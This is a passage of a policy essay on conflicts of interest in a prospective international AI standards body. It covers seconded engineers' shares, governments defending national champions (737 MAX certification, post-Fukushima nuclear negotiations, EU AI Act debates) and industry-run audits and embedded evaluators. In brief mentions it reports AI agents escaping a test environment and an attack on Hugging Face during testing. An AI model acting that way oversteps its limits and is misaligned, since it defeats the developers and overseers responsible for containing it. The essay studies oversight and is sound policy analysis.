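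Neither country's rules would automatically apply to an international body. If the body copied ICAO's rules, a secondee who declared a conflict of interest could keep working once the body had found a way to manage it.

### Shares make the problem worse

Public employers already struggle to match developers' salaries, and the shares that developers give their employees widen the gap. Technology companies typically hand over these shares in stages over about four years, and anyone who leaves early loses those not yet received. An engineer who joined a standards body could therefore give up far more than the difference in salary.

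The shares that seconded experts keep in their companies would create a conflict of interest. Suppose an engineer holds $5 million in shares and helps write a standard that lowers the company's value by 1%. The engineer would lose $50,000, about three months' pay at the top of the ordinary US federal scale. The body could require experts to sell their shares, but shares in a private company are hard to sell unless the company arranges the sale.

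Companies can also use shares to keep former staff quiet. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit documents to take back shares that departing employees had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares back, and it dropped the terms after they became public. An engineer who signed would have had good reason to say little to a standards body about what went wrong at the company.

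Secondment would solve the recruitment problem because engineers could keep receiving their company's salary and shares. For the same reason, it would create the strongest conflict of interest. If the body required engineers to resign and sell their shares, its experts would be more independent, but it would probably recruit fewer of them.

### What the body would miss without industry experience

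The argument for employing people from developers anyway is that without them, the body might not understand what a company showed it. Suppose a developer reports that its new model failed every hacking test. Someone who has run such tests would ask how many attempts the model got, which tools it had, and whether the testers used the final version. They would also know which internal records should exist, so they could ask for any that were missing.

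Former employees are not always sympathetic to their old companies. Some leave because they think the company takes too many risks, and they may favour rules that are too strict. The body could benefit from employing both critical and sympathetic former employees, just as it benefits from advisers with opposed biases.

The earlier model of biased advice gives a rough idea of how useful former staff would be. In that model, if the body let a developer who wanted a standard 0.2 too lax decide, the expected squared error was 0.040. Suppose a former employee who has sold their shares knows just as much but wants a standard only 0.1 too lax. If the body lets this person decide, the error falls to 0.010. A neutral official whose typical error is 0.15 would do worse, at about 0.023, and would need a typical error below 0.1 to do better than the former employee.

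But these figures apply only if the former employee's knowledge is up to date. Someone who left two years ago may not know how the newest models work. The IAEA can keep a type A expert for up to seven years because reactors change slowly. An AI body would need new people much more often. That makes short secondments attractive, but it also means more people would be about to return to a developer.

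### Borrowed staff or former staff?

The first two tests for a channel are what the body would lack without it and whether anyone else could supply that. Without industry experience, the body would lack practical knowledge of how developers train models and what records they keep. Former employees could supply most of this knowledge, and the safety institutes already have some. Current employees would be hard to replace mainly on questions about the newest models.

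Rivalry, the subject of the third test, would help to some extent. Engineers from competing developers could check one another's drafts. No company would want a competitor's secondee to read its unpublished test results and then return to their employer, so the body could restrict such material to its own staff, much as the IAEA restricts confidential safeguards information. But the field is small, many engineers learned the same methods, and some have worked for several of the same companies, so rivals might well share an assumption that an outsider would question.

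Secondment does worst on the fourth test, whether the body could detect a slant. A paper from an observer organisation has that organisation's name on it, but a draft doesn't show which paragraphs a secondee wrote, and even comparing successive drafts wouldn't show who had suggested what. The body could record who wrote each part of a first draft and who normally employs them, and publish this with the draft. It could also have its permanent staff, including former developer employees who have sold their shares, write the first drafts, and then ask the seconded engineers to find the mistakes.

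## Would governments speak for their own AI companies?

A seconded engineer can slant a draft, but governments decide whether to adopt it. A frontier developer would gain a lot if its home government argued its case in an international AI standards body. Governments sometimes do this on purpose because they value a company's jobs, exports or strategic importance. They can also do it unintentionally: a regulator with too few engineers may accept a company's judgement as its own, and other countries may then rely on that regulator. The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented example of this.

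### Relying on the country that certified the aircraft

The state of design is the country whose authority certifies an aircraft type. An importing country's regulator acts as a "validating authority", which reviews the home regulator's decisions and checks the aircraft against its own rules, according to the House of Commons of Canada's *A Study of Aircraft Certification in Canada in Light of Two Incidents*. It makes sense not to repeat all the certification work, because few countries have enough test pilots and software specialists to examine an airliner from scratch. But the arrangement also lets one regulator's mistake spread to every country that flies the aircraft.

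The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, and Boeing employees did much of the checking. US law allows the FAA to authorise company staff to judge, on its behalf, whether parts of a design meet its rules. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) calls such delegation common practice around the world, and says that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays involved. The FAA set up this review itself, with experts from NASA and nine foreign or regional authorities.

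The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which could push the plane's nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose back down automatically. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, a faulty reading activated MCAS more than 20 times while the pilots struggled to regain control. The crash killed all 189 people on board. In March 2019, another false reading led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which killed 157 people.

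### What the authorities knew about the software

The FAA knew about MCAS but didn't fully understand how Boeing had changed it. Boeing first designed it for unusual high-speed turns, then adapted it for low speeds and made it much more aggressive. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing hadn't updated the certification documents to match. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had too few specialists, and some of them knew little about key parts of the aircraft. The agency had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and couldn't independently assess Boeing's work on it. The reviewers also reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who made decisions for the FAA.

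The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure was harsher in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which blamed the FAA's weak oversight on "regulatory capture". In 2013, a Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, which would avoid stricter certification and extra pilot training. In 2016, another employee in the same role raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, but nobody passed those concerns on to the FAA. The committee also documented cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's experts and sided with Boeing.

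Democratic staff wrote the House report, so its choice of words may be partly political. Its facts are harder to dismiss, because the staff drew on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. Still, understaffing and poor communication could explain the failure over MCAS even if no FAA official wanted to favour Boeing. The result was the same for other countries, because the American certificate they relied on contained Boeing's assumptions.

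Some foreign authorities also knew about MCAS. Brazil's regulator, ANAC, says it identified differences between the MAX and earlier 737s in an evaluation published in January 2018, and required airlines to train pilots on MCAS before flying the aircraft. American pilots' manuals didn't mention it. ANAC noticed something important that the FAA had left out, perhaps because Brazil has its own aircraft manufacturer, Embraer, and a regulator used to certifying airliners. However, ANAC doesn't claim to have discovered the danger of relying on a single sensor.

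Canada's certification director told MPs, in a hearing transcribed by openparliament.ca, that Canada asked about MCAS while validating the MAX in 2016. One MP reminded him that he had earlier said he was satisfied with the explanation. Transport Canada wrote two concern papers about other matters, the aircraft's behaviour near a stall and an anomaly in its automatic flight controls. It approved the MAX in June 2017 with both papers unresolved. Boeing had asked for approval that month so it could deliver aircraft to Canadian airlines on time, and the papers mention avoiding delays for those airlines.

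Canadian officials insisted that delivery dates affect only the order of their work. Even so, an importing country is not necessarily a neutral check on an exporter, because its own companies may be waiting for the product.

### Three days in March 2019

The Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March. The next day the FAA told other countries that it had no data from which to draw conclusions or take action, so the MAX could keep flying. By 12 March, authorities in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Singapore and several other countries had grounded it, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had banned it from European airspace. That evening the FAA's acting head said that its review had found "no systemic performance issues" and that no other authority had sent data to justify a grounding.

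On the morning of 13 March, Boeing showed FAA officials flight traces from the two crashes side by side. It also told them that investigators had found a wing-flap part in the retracted position, and MCAS activates only when the flaps are retracted. The FAA grounded the aircraft at 3 p.m., citing this evidence and newly refined satellite data.

The FAA had a defensible reason to wait, so the delay doesn't necessarily mean it was protecting Boeing. Nobody had yet read the flight recorders, and the FAA didn't usually ground aircraft on suspicion alone. The foreign authorities acted as a precaution, which was easier for them because the certificate in doubt wasn't their own. Europe is also the home of Airbus, although there is no sign that this influenced its decision. It is more worrying that some of the evidence that changed the FAA's mind came from Boeing.

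The groundings abroad mattered because only 74 of the 387 MAX aircraft in service belonged to US airlines. Foreign authorities could ground most of the others without US agreement.

They also became less willing to rely on the FAA. Patrick Ky, who ran EASA, told the European Parliament that other authorities would probably want a second opinion once the FAA cleared the MAX. He added, "It was not like this a year ago" (AIN, *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship*, 2019). EASA insisted on approving Boeing's design changes itself and reviewed safety-critical systems that its agreement with the United States had left to the FAA. It also wanted both accidents fully explained and pilots adequately trained.

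About 20 European experts did this work, and by September 2019 they had gone through more than 500 documents and actions. Ky admitted that his staff of 800 could not analyse all the software of even European manufacturers. A second opinion is therefore realistic only for the most dangerous parts of a product. A Canadian parliamentary committee later recommended more scepticism towards aircraft that the FAA had approved, CKOM reported.

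### Reactor safety after Fukushima

In nuclear power, governments have resisted stricter international rules more openly. In June 2011, three months after the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano proposed safety reviews of reactors chosen at random. States would agree in advance to let the agency send experts to any of their plants. He suggested reviewing one reactor in ten over three years, or about 15 a year.

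Countries with large or growing reactor fleets, reportedly including the United States, China and India, wanted reviews to remain voluntary. Germany, France and Switzerland were among those that wanted more than voluntary reviews. The action plan that IAEA members adopted in September 2011 only "strongly encouraged" states to host reviews. It asked each country with nuclear plants to volunteer for at least one operational safety mission in the next three years, so a government could still choose which plant was reviewed.

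In December 2013, Switzerland proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which then had 77 parties. It would have required new plants to be designed to prevent accidents and avoid long-term contamination of the surrounding land, and existing plants to pursue the same goals. According to Dahl's *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step*, this would have put pressure on countries to bring old plants closer to the standard of new ones. The United States lobbied against the amendment, and Russia and Canada also signalled opposition.

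The parties met in Vienna on 9 February 2015. When they could not agree on the Swiss text, the conference's president, Rafael Grossi of Argentina, offered a declaration as "an alternative consensus outcome", according to the IAEA. All the parties accepted this Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety. It kept the main Swiss ideas but is not binding, and it calls for improvements to old plants only where they are "reasonably practicable".

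Hans Wanner, Switzerland's chief nuclear regulator, gave two rather different verdicts on the outcome. Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* quotes him saying that without the support of the major nuclear-energy countries, "the goal of improving nuclear safety worldwide wasn't achieved". In *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, an announcement by his agency, ENSI, he called the result a success for Switzerland and the world. The principles did survive, and the German Environment Ministry notes that countries have to report on how they put them into practice. However, a country that reports slow progress does not violate any treaty.

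### Were these governments protecting their industries?

The opponents had at least three possible motives, and the evidence for them differs.

| Motive | Evidence for it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and reputation | US plants faced cheap gas, and upgrades could have pushed some to close | France had a huge reactor fleet but joined the rest of the EU |
| Sovereignty | States regard reactor safety as a national responsibility | The amendment set goals and left national regulators in charge |
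| Legal difficulty | Ratification by parliaments could have taken years | A slow amendment would still have been stronger than none |

The legal objection had a real basis. Under the convention, an amendment takes effect only once three-quarters of the parties, in this case 58 countries, have ratified it. Reuters' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* mentions the fear that the amendment would get stuck in parliaments. A declaration avoided this problem because everyone could start applying it immediately. It also spared reactor owners a binding obligation to pay for upgrades, so the outcome is consistent with either a legal or a commercial motive.

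But an amendment would have bound only the countries that ratified it, so if the United States had only wanted to avoid a slow or burdensome treaty change, it could have let others adopt the amendment and stayed out. A report carried by Swissinfo suggests that the American nuclear industry would have suffered if staying out had led other countries to believe that the United States took safety less seriously. The same report quotes the nuclear expert Edwin Lyman on the worry that upgrade costs could push struggling plants "over the edge".

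The United States might also have disliked two classes of members in one treaty. *Remarks by Ambassador-at-Large Grigory Berdennikov, head of the Russian delegation* (Berdennikov, 2015) stressed the importance of reaching consensus. Commercial concerns probably influenced the American position, but nothing published shows that a reactor company wrote it.

France may also have had a commercial reason to support the amendment. EU countries had already adopted similar safety objectives in a binding directive in July 2014, so French plants would have faced much the same requirements anyway. The amendment would have imposed them on foreign competitors too. A government can help its companies by supporting a strict standard as well as by opposing one.

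### Europe's argument over Mistral

A similar dispute arose over AI in 2023, when the EU was negotiating its AI Act. In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, the general-purpose models that developers adapt for many uses. They preferred codes of conduct, initially without penalties. Mistral AI, a promising developer, was based in France, and Aleph Alpha was based in Germany. Cédric O, a former French digital minister then advising Mistral, argued publicly against strict rules.

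The three governments also argued on principle that the law should regulate risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Italy took this position without a comparable company to defend, so protecting national champions can't be the whole explanation.

The governments got only part of what they wanted. The EU's December deal kept binding duties for general-purpose models and added stricter ones for the most powerful, but it treated open-source models more leniently. Two months later Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which embarrassed politicians who had defended Mistral as a European alternative to the American companies. A government that speaks for a national champion can't be sure that the company will stay independent of foreign rivals.

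### The United States and China in 2026

At the Security Council in September 2026, the United States opposed a global regulatory body for AI. President Trump told the UN General Assembly the same month that warnings about AI safety were a "hoax", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). This objection is much broader than any that an American government made to the Swiss amendment, and it suits companies that want no new rules.

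Two company leaders may have had a more direct effect on domestic policy. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the White House had considered a regulator run jointly with industry and had drafted an executive order. Its unnamed sources said the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly objected. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. This account relies on 李's Chinese summary of the story, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

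If the report is right, it is stronger evidence of influence than attendance lists, since it describes a draft that failed to advance after companies objected. But the report relies on anonymous sources, and the order might have stalled anyway, because the midterm elections were approaching and the president was not a natural supporter of AI regulation. Nvidia makes chips and is not mainly a frontier developer, so it could lose sales if safety rules slowed the training of large models, even if the developers were content with the rules.

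The White House later signed a voluntary accord on internal controls with six companies. The United States would still enter an international negotiation without a binding federal regime of its own, which would make it harder to ask other countries to adopt binding rules.

In July 2025, China became the first major power to formally propose an international AI organisation, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026). Premier Li Qiang presented the idea of a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which China suggested as its headquarters. The proposal emphasised cooperation and help for countries with less access to AI, and the organisation would not necessarily inspect anyone. Chinese developers could benefit if such help led more countries to adopt their models, many of which anyone can download. But it is a guess that this motivated Beijing, which also has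 diplomatic reasons to court developing countries.

In the Völkerrechtsblog post, Jianyun Huang of Sun Yat-sen University imagines a stronger organisation than China has described. It would have binding safety standards, compliance checks, and an advisory council that gave developers, affected communities and governments an equal voice. Huang's design is not Chinese policy, so it doesn't show that Beijing would accept inspections of Alibaba.

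It is also harder to tell who is influencing whom in China. The government has great power over the country's technology companies, so a company that publicly supports a Chinese proposal may be showing loyalty more than lobbying. An AI standards body that hears the same argument from the Chinese government and a Chinese developer should not count it as two independent opinions.

### A champion that its government switched off

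The US government doesn't treat its leading developers simply as clients. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

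No company would ask for such an order. The government's security concerns clearly outweighed Anthropic's commercial interests, as they did when export controls prevented Nvidia from selling its best chips to China. But the order was not a model for international safety policy, because it distinguished between users by nationality and gave people in other countries no say. A national government can be tough on a company and still represent the company's foreign users poorly.

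The US government also can't speak for all American developers at once. In September, Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk of xAI publicly supported slowing the development of frontier models, while Zuckerberg argued that companies already had good reasons to move safely. Fladgate reports that Amodei also asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that developers could coordinate on safety. The head of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that law, replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests and warned that they might look like attempts to keep out competitors.

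The president's position was therefore closer to Zuckerberg's and Huang's than to that of the people running four leading developers. Companies that want no new standard have an advantage because a government can satisfy them by doing nothing. A company that wants one has to persuade officials to write it, usually over a competitor's objections.

### When nearly every developer has one of two home countries

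Most frontier developers are American or Chinese. On a council like ICAO's, these two countries could not block a standard by themselves, because it could still pass by 34 votes to 2. But the governments with authority over most of the developers would then have rejected the standard. If the body decided by consensus, as the nuclear conference did in Vienna, either country could hold out for weaker wording.

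Other countries would have a different interest. Five days after the Finnish-Norwegian appeal, Singapore proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards. By late November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration in support. The legislators argue that countries without big AI laboratories are putting AI into public services and critical infrastructure with no say over how companies build it. Like Switzerland in the nuclear dispute, these countries could write a good proposal and find plenty of backers, but still have to weaken it to keep the main producers' support.

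In aviation, importing countries got around this problem by refusing to let the MAX fly, and they could similarly threaten to keep an unsafe AI model out of their markets. That threat would be much less effective against a model that its developer had not released yet. The incidents that Biometric Update describes, including the attack on Hugging Face, all happened during testing. A ban on sales in Brazil would not have stopped agents from escaping a test environment in California. Only the home country could have ordered the developer to change how it ran the test.

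A state-of-design system for AI would also start with weaker home regulators than aviation had. The FAA had the legal power to refuse Boeing a certificate and still failed to understand MCAS. CAISI can test an unreleased model only if the company agrees, and foreign institutes have no right to test it either. In September, Anthropic decided not to give Britain's AI Security Institute its Mythos 5.1 model for testing before release.

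Rivalry between the United States and China might help the body a little, because each government would happily point out flaws in the other's claims. But it could do so only if it knew the facts. American experts can download and study many leading Chinese models, while Chinese experts can't do the same with closed American ones. The two governments would probably take the same position on inspections of their own developers.

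### How much would the body need the home governments?

Developers' home governments would be members of the body, so it could not decline to hear from them as it could from an observer. It would also depend heavily on them, because they can order a developer to hand over records or stop a dangerous test. Safety institutes in other countries could repeat some tests on released models, but they could not replace these legal powers.

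The more serious difficulty is that when a government opposes a testing requirement, officials from other countries can't easily tell whether it is protecting a company, defending its sovereignty or making a sound technical point. A company may have made its request to a ministry months earlier. Disagreements among a country's developers could also disappear before the meeting, because its delegation has to present one national position.

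The body could ask governments to publish what companies told them before each negotiation, but some would refuse, and others would leave out private conversations. Asking for the tests behind a technical objection would probably work better. The body could also require a team from a country with no frontier developer to repeat the most important tests before other countries rely on a home government's approval of a model. The team would need access to the model before release, which the home government would have to guarantee by law.

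## Would private audits let developers set the rules they are checked against?

Private audits let a regulator rely on checks that it doesn't have the staff to carry out. Airlines and nuclear plant operators set up such audits long ago and still pay for them. The audits have probably improved safety, and governments rely on them for some purposes. But public rules already existed when these industries began auditing themselves. Frontier developers are planning their audits before governments have agreed what a safe model is, so they could write much of the standard that an international AI body would later adopt.

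### IATA's audit of airlines

Airlines often sell seats on one another's flights, and they used to inspect each partner separately. In 2003 IATA, the airlines' trade association, introduced the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) so that one inspection could satisfy many partners.

IATA writes the roughly 900 criteria with specialists from airlines. The criteria cover subjects from pilot training and maintenance to cargo and security. Many turn ICAO's standards, which are addressed to governments, into instructions for an airline, and the rest are practices the industry considers sensible. The airline pays for the audit. IATA-approved auditors spend about a week checking whether the airline's manuals contain each procedure and whether its staff follow it. The airline must correct any breach of a standard that they find to join IATA's register or stay on it. The next full audit normally comes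 two years later.

Anyone can look up which airlines are on the register, but the audit report stays confidential unless the airline agrees to share it. An airline that loses its place on the register can't remain an IATA member and may lose partners.

Governments also use the audit. A US airline that wants to sell seats on a foreign partner's flights under its own name must first check the partner's safety. Since 2004, the FAA has let airlines use IOSA for this check. Some countries require their airlines to be on the register.

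IATA regularly reports that registered airlines have fewer accidents per flight than other airlines, in some years only about half as many. That doesn't prove the audit prevents accidents, because registered airlines also tend to have more money, newer aircraft and stricter national regulators. The audit can also miss problems that start outside the airline. In June 2020, Pakistan's aviation minister said that about 260 of the country's 860 pilots held suspect licences. The authorities eventually cancelled far fewer, but the EU suspended Pakistan International Airlines until late 2024, even though the airline was an IATA member and so had been subject to IOSA.

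### Peer reviews of nuclear plants

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. They feared that another accident at any plant could force all the others to close.

INPO reviews each plant about every two years. A team of around 20 people, some of them engineers from other utilities, spends about two weeks watching the plant's staff at work. The team compares what it sees with INPO's own criteria, which are stricter than the legal minimum set by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5, and reports the results to the utility's chief executive. The utilities pay for the reviews through their membership dues.

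INPO has no power to close a plant, so it relies on embarrassment and financial pressure. It discusses the grades at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives. The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and takes the grades into account when it sets premiums. The public never sees the reports. NRC staff can read them at the plant but don't normally take copies.

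This pressure may not achieve much without a public regulator behind it. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO wrote to the owner's board only after the shutdown, in early 1988, and blamed senior management. The company's president and chairman soon left.

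The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) has organised similar reviews around the world since 1989, three years after the Chernobyl accident. Its members pay for them, and the reports are confidential. After Fukushima, the members agreed to a review of every plant at least once every four years instead of every six. A bad review leads to follow-up visits and pressure from other operators, but WANO cannot order anyone to stop a reactor.

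American plants did improve after INPO began its work. The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year around 1980 and less than one a year by 2000. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but over the same period the NRC tightened its rules and utilities learned to run their plants more profitably. INPO's reviews also missed at least one serious problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid without INPO or the NRC noticing.

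### How private criteria become public rules

A regulator can adopt a private standard by naming it in a regulation, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does this with the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code for boilers and pressure vessels. Committees of engineers from vendors, utilities, government and universities write the code. The NRC then reviews each new edition, adds conditions where it disagrees, and makes the result binding. This saves the NRC a lot of drafting. It works because the NRC has its own engineers, who can tell which parts of the code to reject.

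A regulator can also accept the private body's verdict without changing its criteria, as the FAA does with IOSA. The NRC went further with the training of nuclear plant staff. Congress told it in 1982 to issue rules or guidance on training, and it responded with a policy statement endorsing INPO's accreditation programme. The campaign group Public Citizen sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had required binding rules. The NRC issued them in 1993, but it still treats INPO accreditation as a way of meeting them.

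Relying on a private body can also keep information from the public. Another group sued the NRC for INPO reports in its possession, but lost the case in 1992. The court ruled that the NRC could keep the reports secret because INPO had provided them voluntarily and didn't normally publish them.

NucNet reports that the IAEA also welcomed greater participation by WANO in its activities, particularly in developing safety standards. WANO's reviewers have seen inside nearly every nuclear plant in the world, so the IAEA has good reason to ask for their help. But they could also bring the industry's idea of a good plant into that work.

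### Hassabis's proposal for a financial-style regulator

AI has no code or register like these yet. In July 2026, Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States create a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that American stockbrokers pay for and, with few exceptions, must join by law. It writes rules, examines firms, and can fine or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), must approve its rules and can overturn its penalties.

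Hassabis's body would first choose benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. Developers of those models would voluntarily share new ones with it up to 30 days before release. It would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology and for signs of deception, working with federal agencies and the national laboratories where national security was involved. Once the tests had proved effective, no frontier model could enter the US market without passing them. Models below the frontier would be exempt. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

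Industry would probably provide most of the money. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said independent members would hold a majority on the board. He had spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other developers before he published the plan. Fortune (2026) reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, endorsed it.

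The developers would help write the tests at first. Hassabis wants the body to build its own expertise "eventually" and write tests that the developers haven't seen, so that they can't train their models to pass them. This is a good idea, but he doesn't say whether it would happen before the tests became compulsory. If it happened afterwards, the government would be enforcing tests that the developers had helped design.

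Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic would prefer a federal agency like the FAA, with the power from the start to block a model's release. The agency would still need technical criteria, and it might well ask developers for them. But it could stop a release without waiting until voluntary tests had been shown to work.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

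By September the federal plan had stalled, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were working on a standards body of their own. OpenAI confirmed the talks, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* said that the body would have no government oversight and that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body doesn't appear to have started work by early December.

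Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan's summary of later reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has explained how it would enforce any of this. The founders were also considering whether it should test models itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). They had approached two former White House officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, as possible chief executives. It is unclear who else could join and who would pay. Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, so Meta, one of the largest developers, may stay out.

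| Body | Where its criteria come from | Government's part | What a company that fails can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOSA | IATA, building on ICAO's standards | National regulators enforce their own rules on airlines | Its place on the register and in IATA |
| INPO | INPO and its members | The NRC can shut a plant | Its standing with other operators, and cheaper insurance |
| FINRA | FINRA, with the SEC's approval | The SEC supervises it | The right to sell investments to the public |
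| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | The developers' own organisation | None, according to press reports | Not yet known |

The planned authority would have no equivalent of the SEC, which oversees FINRA and stops brokers from writing their own rules. It would also have no equivalent of the NRC, whose power to close plants made utilities take INPO seriously. But a private body can start quickly, and having shared tests by early 2027 would probably be better than waiting for Congress.

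Certifying auditors might be the authority's most important function. An auditor that wanted work from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic would presumably need the authority's approval, and one with unwelcome methods might not get it. The developers could then influence how auditors work without asking any of them to change a report.

### Outside evaluators with a desk at the company

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised third-party evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic's systems. Sam Altman said that day that OpenAI would do the same.

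This access matters because a lot can go wrong before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final model could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in making this argument because it hopes to do this kind of work, but it is right about the attack. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* proposes that the developer state its safety claims and that evaluators then try to confirm or refute them in public reports. This would make reports easier to compare, although the developer would still choose which claims to make.

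Anthropic has gone furthest. Six employees of the nonprofit METR now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic does not let them see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. It cannot veto METR's findings but can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR can object to these publicly without revealing what they cover.

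Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic has three levels, and evaluators on the lowest do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, started on that level by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more freedom later. This is a sensible way to build trust with a new partner, but it also means an evaluator has to keep the company satisfied to move up.

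On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI presented the agreements as a way to meet its commitments under the White House accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

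Those commitments are looser. The accord, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, asks each company to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of its board. It doesn't create a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and set the standards themselves, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

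At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* adds that they "will aim" to have the board committees review compliance by the same date. Some auditors may therefore start work a month before the company decides what they should check. An auditor hired early could improve the standards, or could help the company write ones it already meets.

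### Why auditors might go easy on a developer

An IOSA audit firm that loses an airline can seek work from more than 400 others on the register. An AI evaluator has perhaps five or six major potential clients, so if one refused to work with it, the evaluator would lose access to a large part of frontier AI.

This problem comes from auditors' need for good relations with developers as well as from money. METR lives mainly on donations, yet one of its staff told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). METR had already acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that this need affected the design of its review. It gave companies a "silent exit option", objected only to redactions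 it considered fairly serious, and sometimes chose not to make an unflattering claim.

METR has also published harsh findings. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey of how staff used the model was too small and badly framed. Anthropic later gave METR its highest level of access, so the criticism evidently did not end the relationship.

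Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who has advised Anthropic's competitor xAI, is more pessimistic. In November he signed a statement attacking Anthropic and claimed that many safety groups privately agreed with it but feared losing relationships or future funding if they signed. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes his conclusion that Anthropic has "almost, but not entirely" captured the groups meant to hold it accountable. Nobody can check what the groups said privately, and some may have had other reasons not to sign, but his claim is consistent with METR's account of its own caution.

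There is decent evidence that changing who picks and pays the auditor makes audits more accurate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire the firms that measured their pollution, and those firms routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment that randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less. Because the experiment made all these changes together, it can't show how much random assignment would have achieved alone.

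California may try something similar. Illinois and California have legislated on AI audits, and California's laws create a register of auditors and set standards for them. In November, a four-person panel appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state license auditors and revoke the licences of those who lack independence or skill. It also suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. The panel further recommended funding public computing with a surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors. That could discourage thorough audits, since developers that bought more auditing would pay more tax.

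If the state assigned auditors, a developer could not pick a lenient one. The developer could still make an audit difficult by handing over records slowly or interpreting the auditor's access rights narrowly, unless the law specified exactly what auditors could see.

### The "cartel" objection

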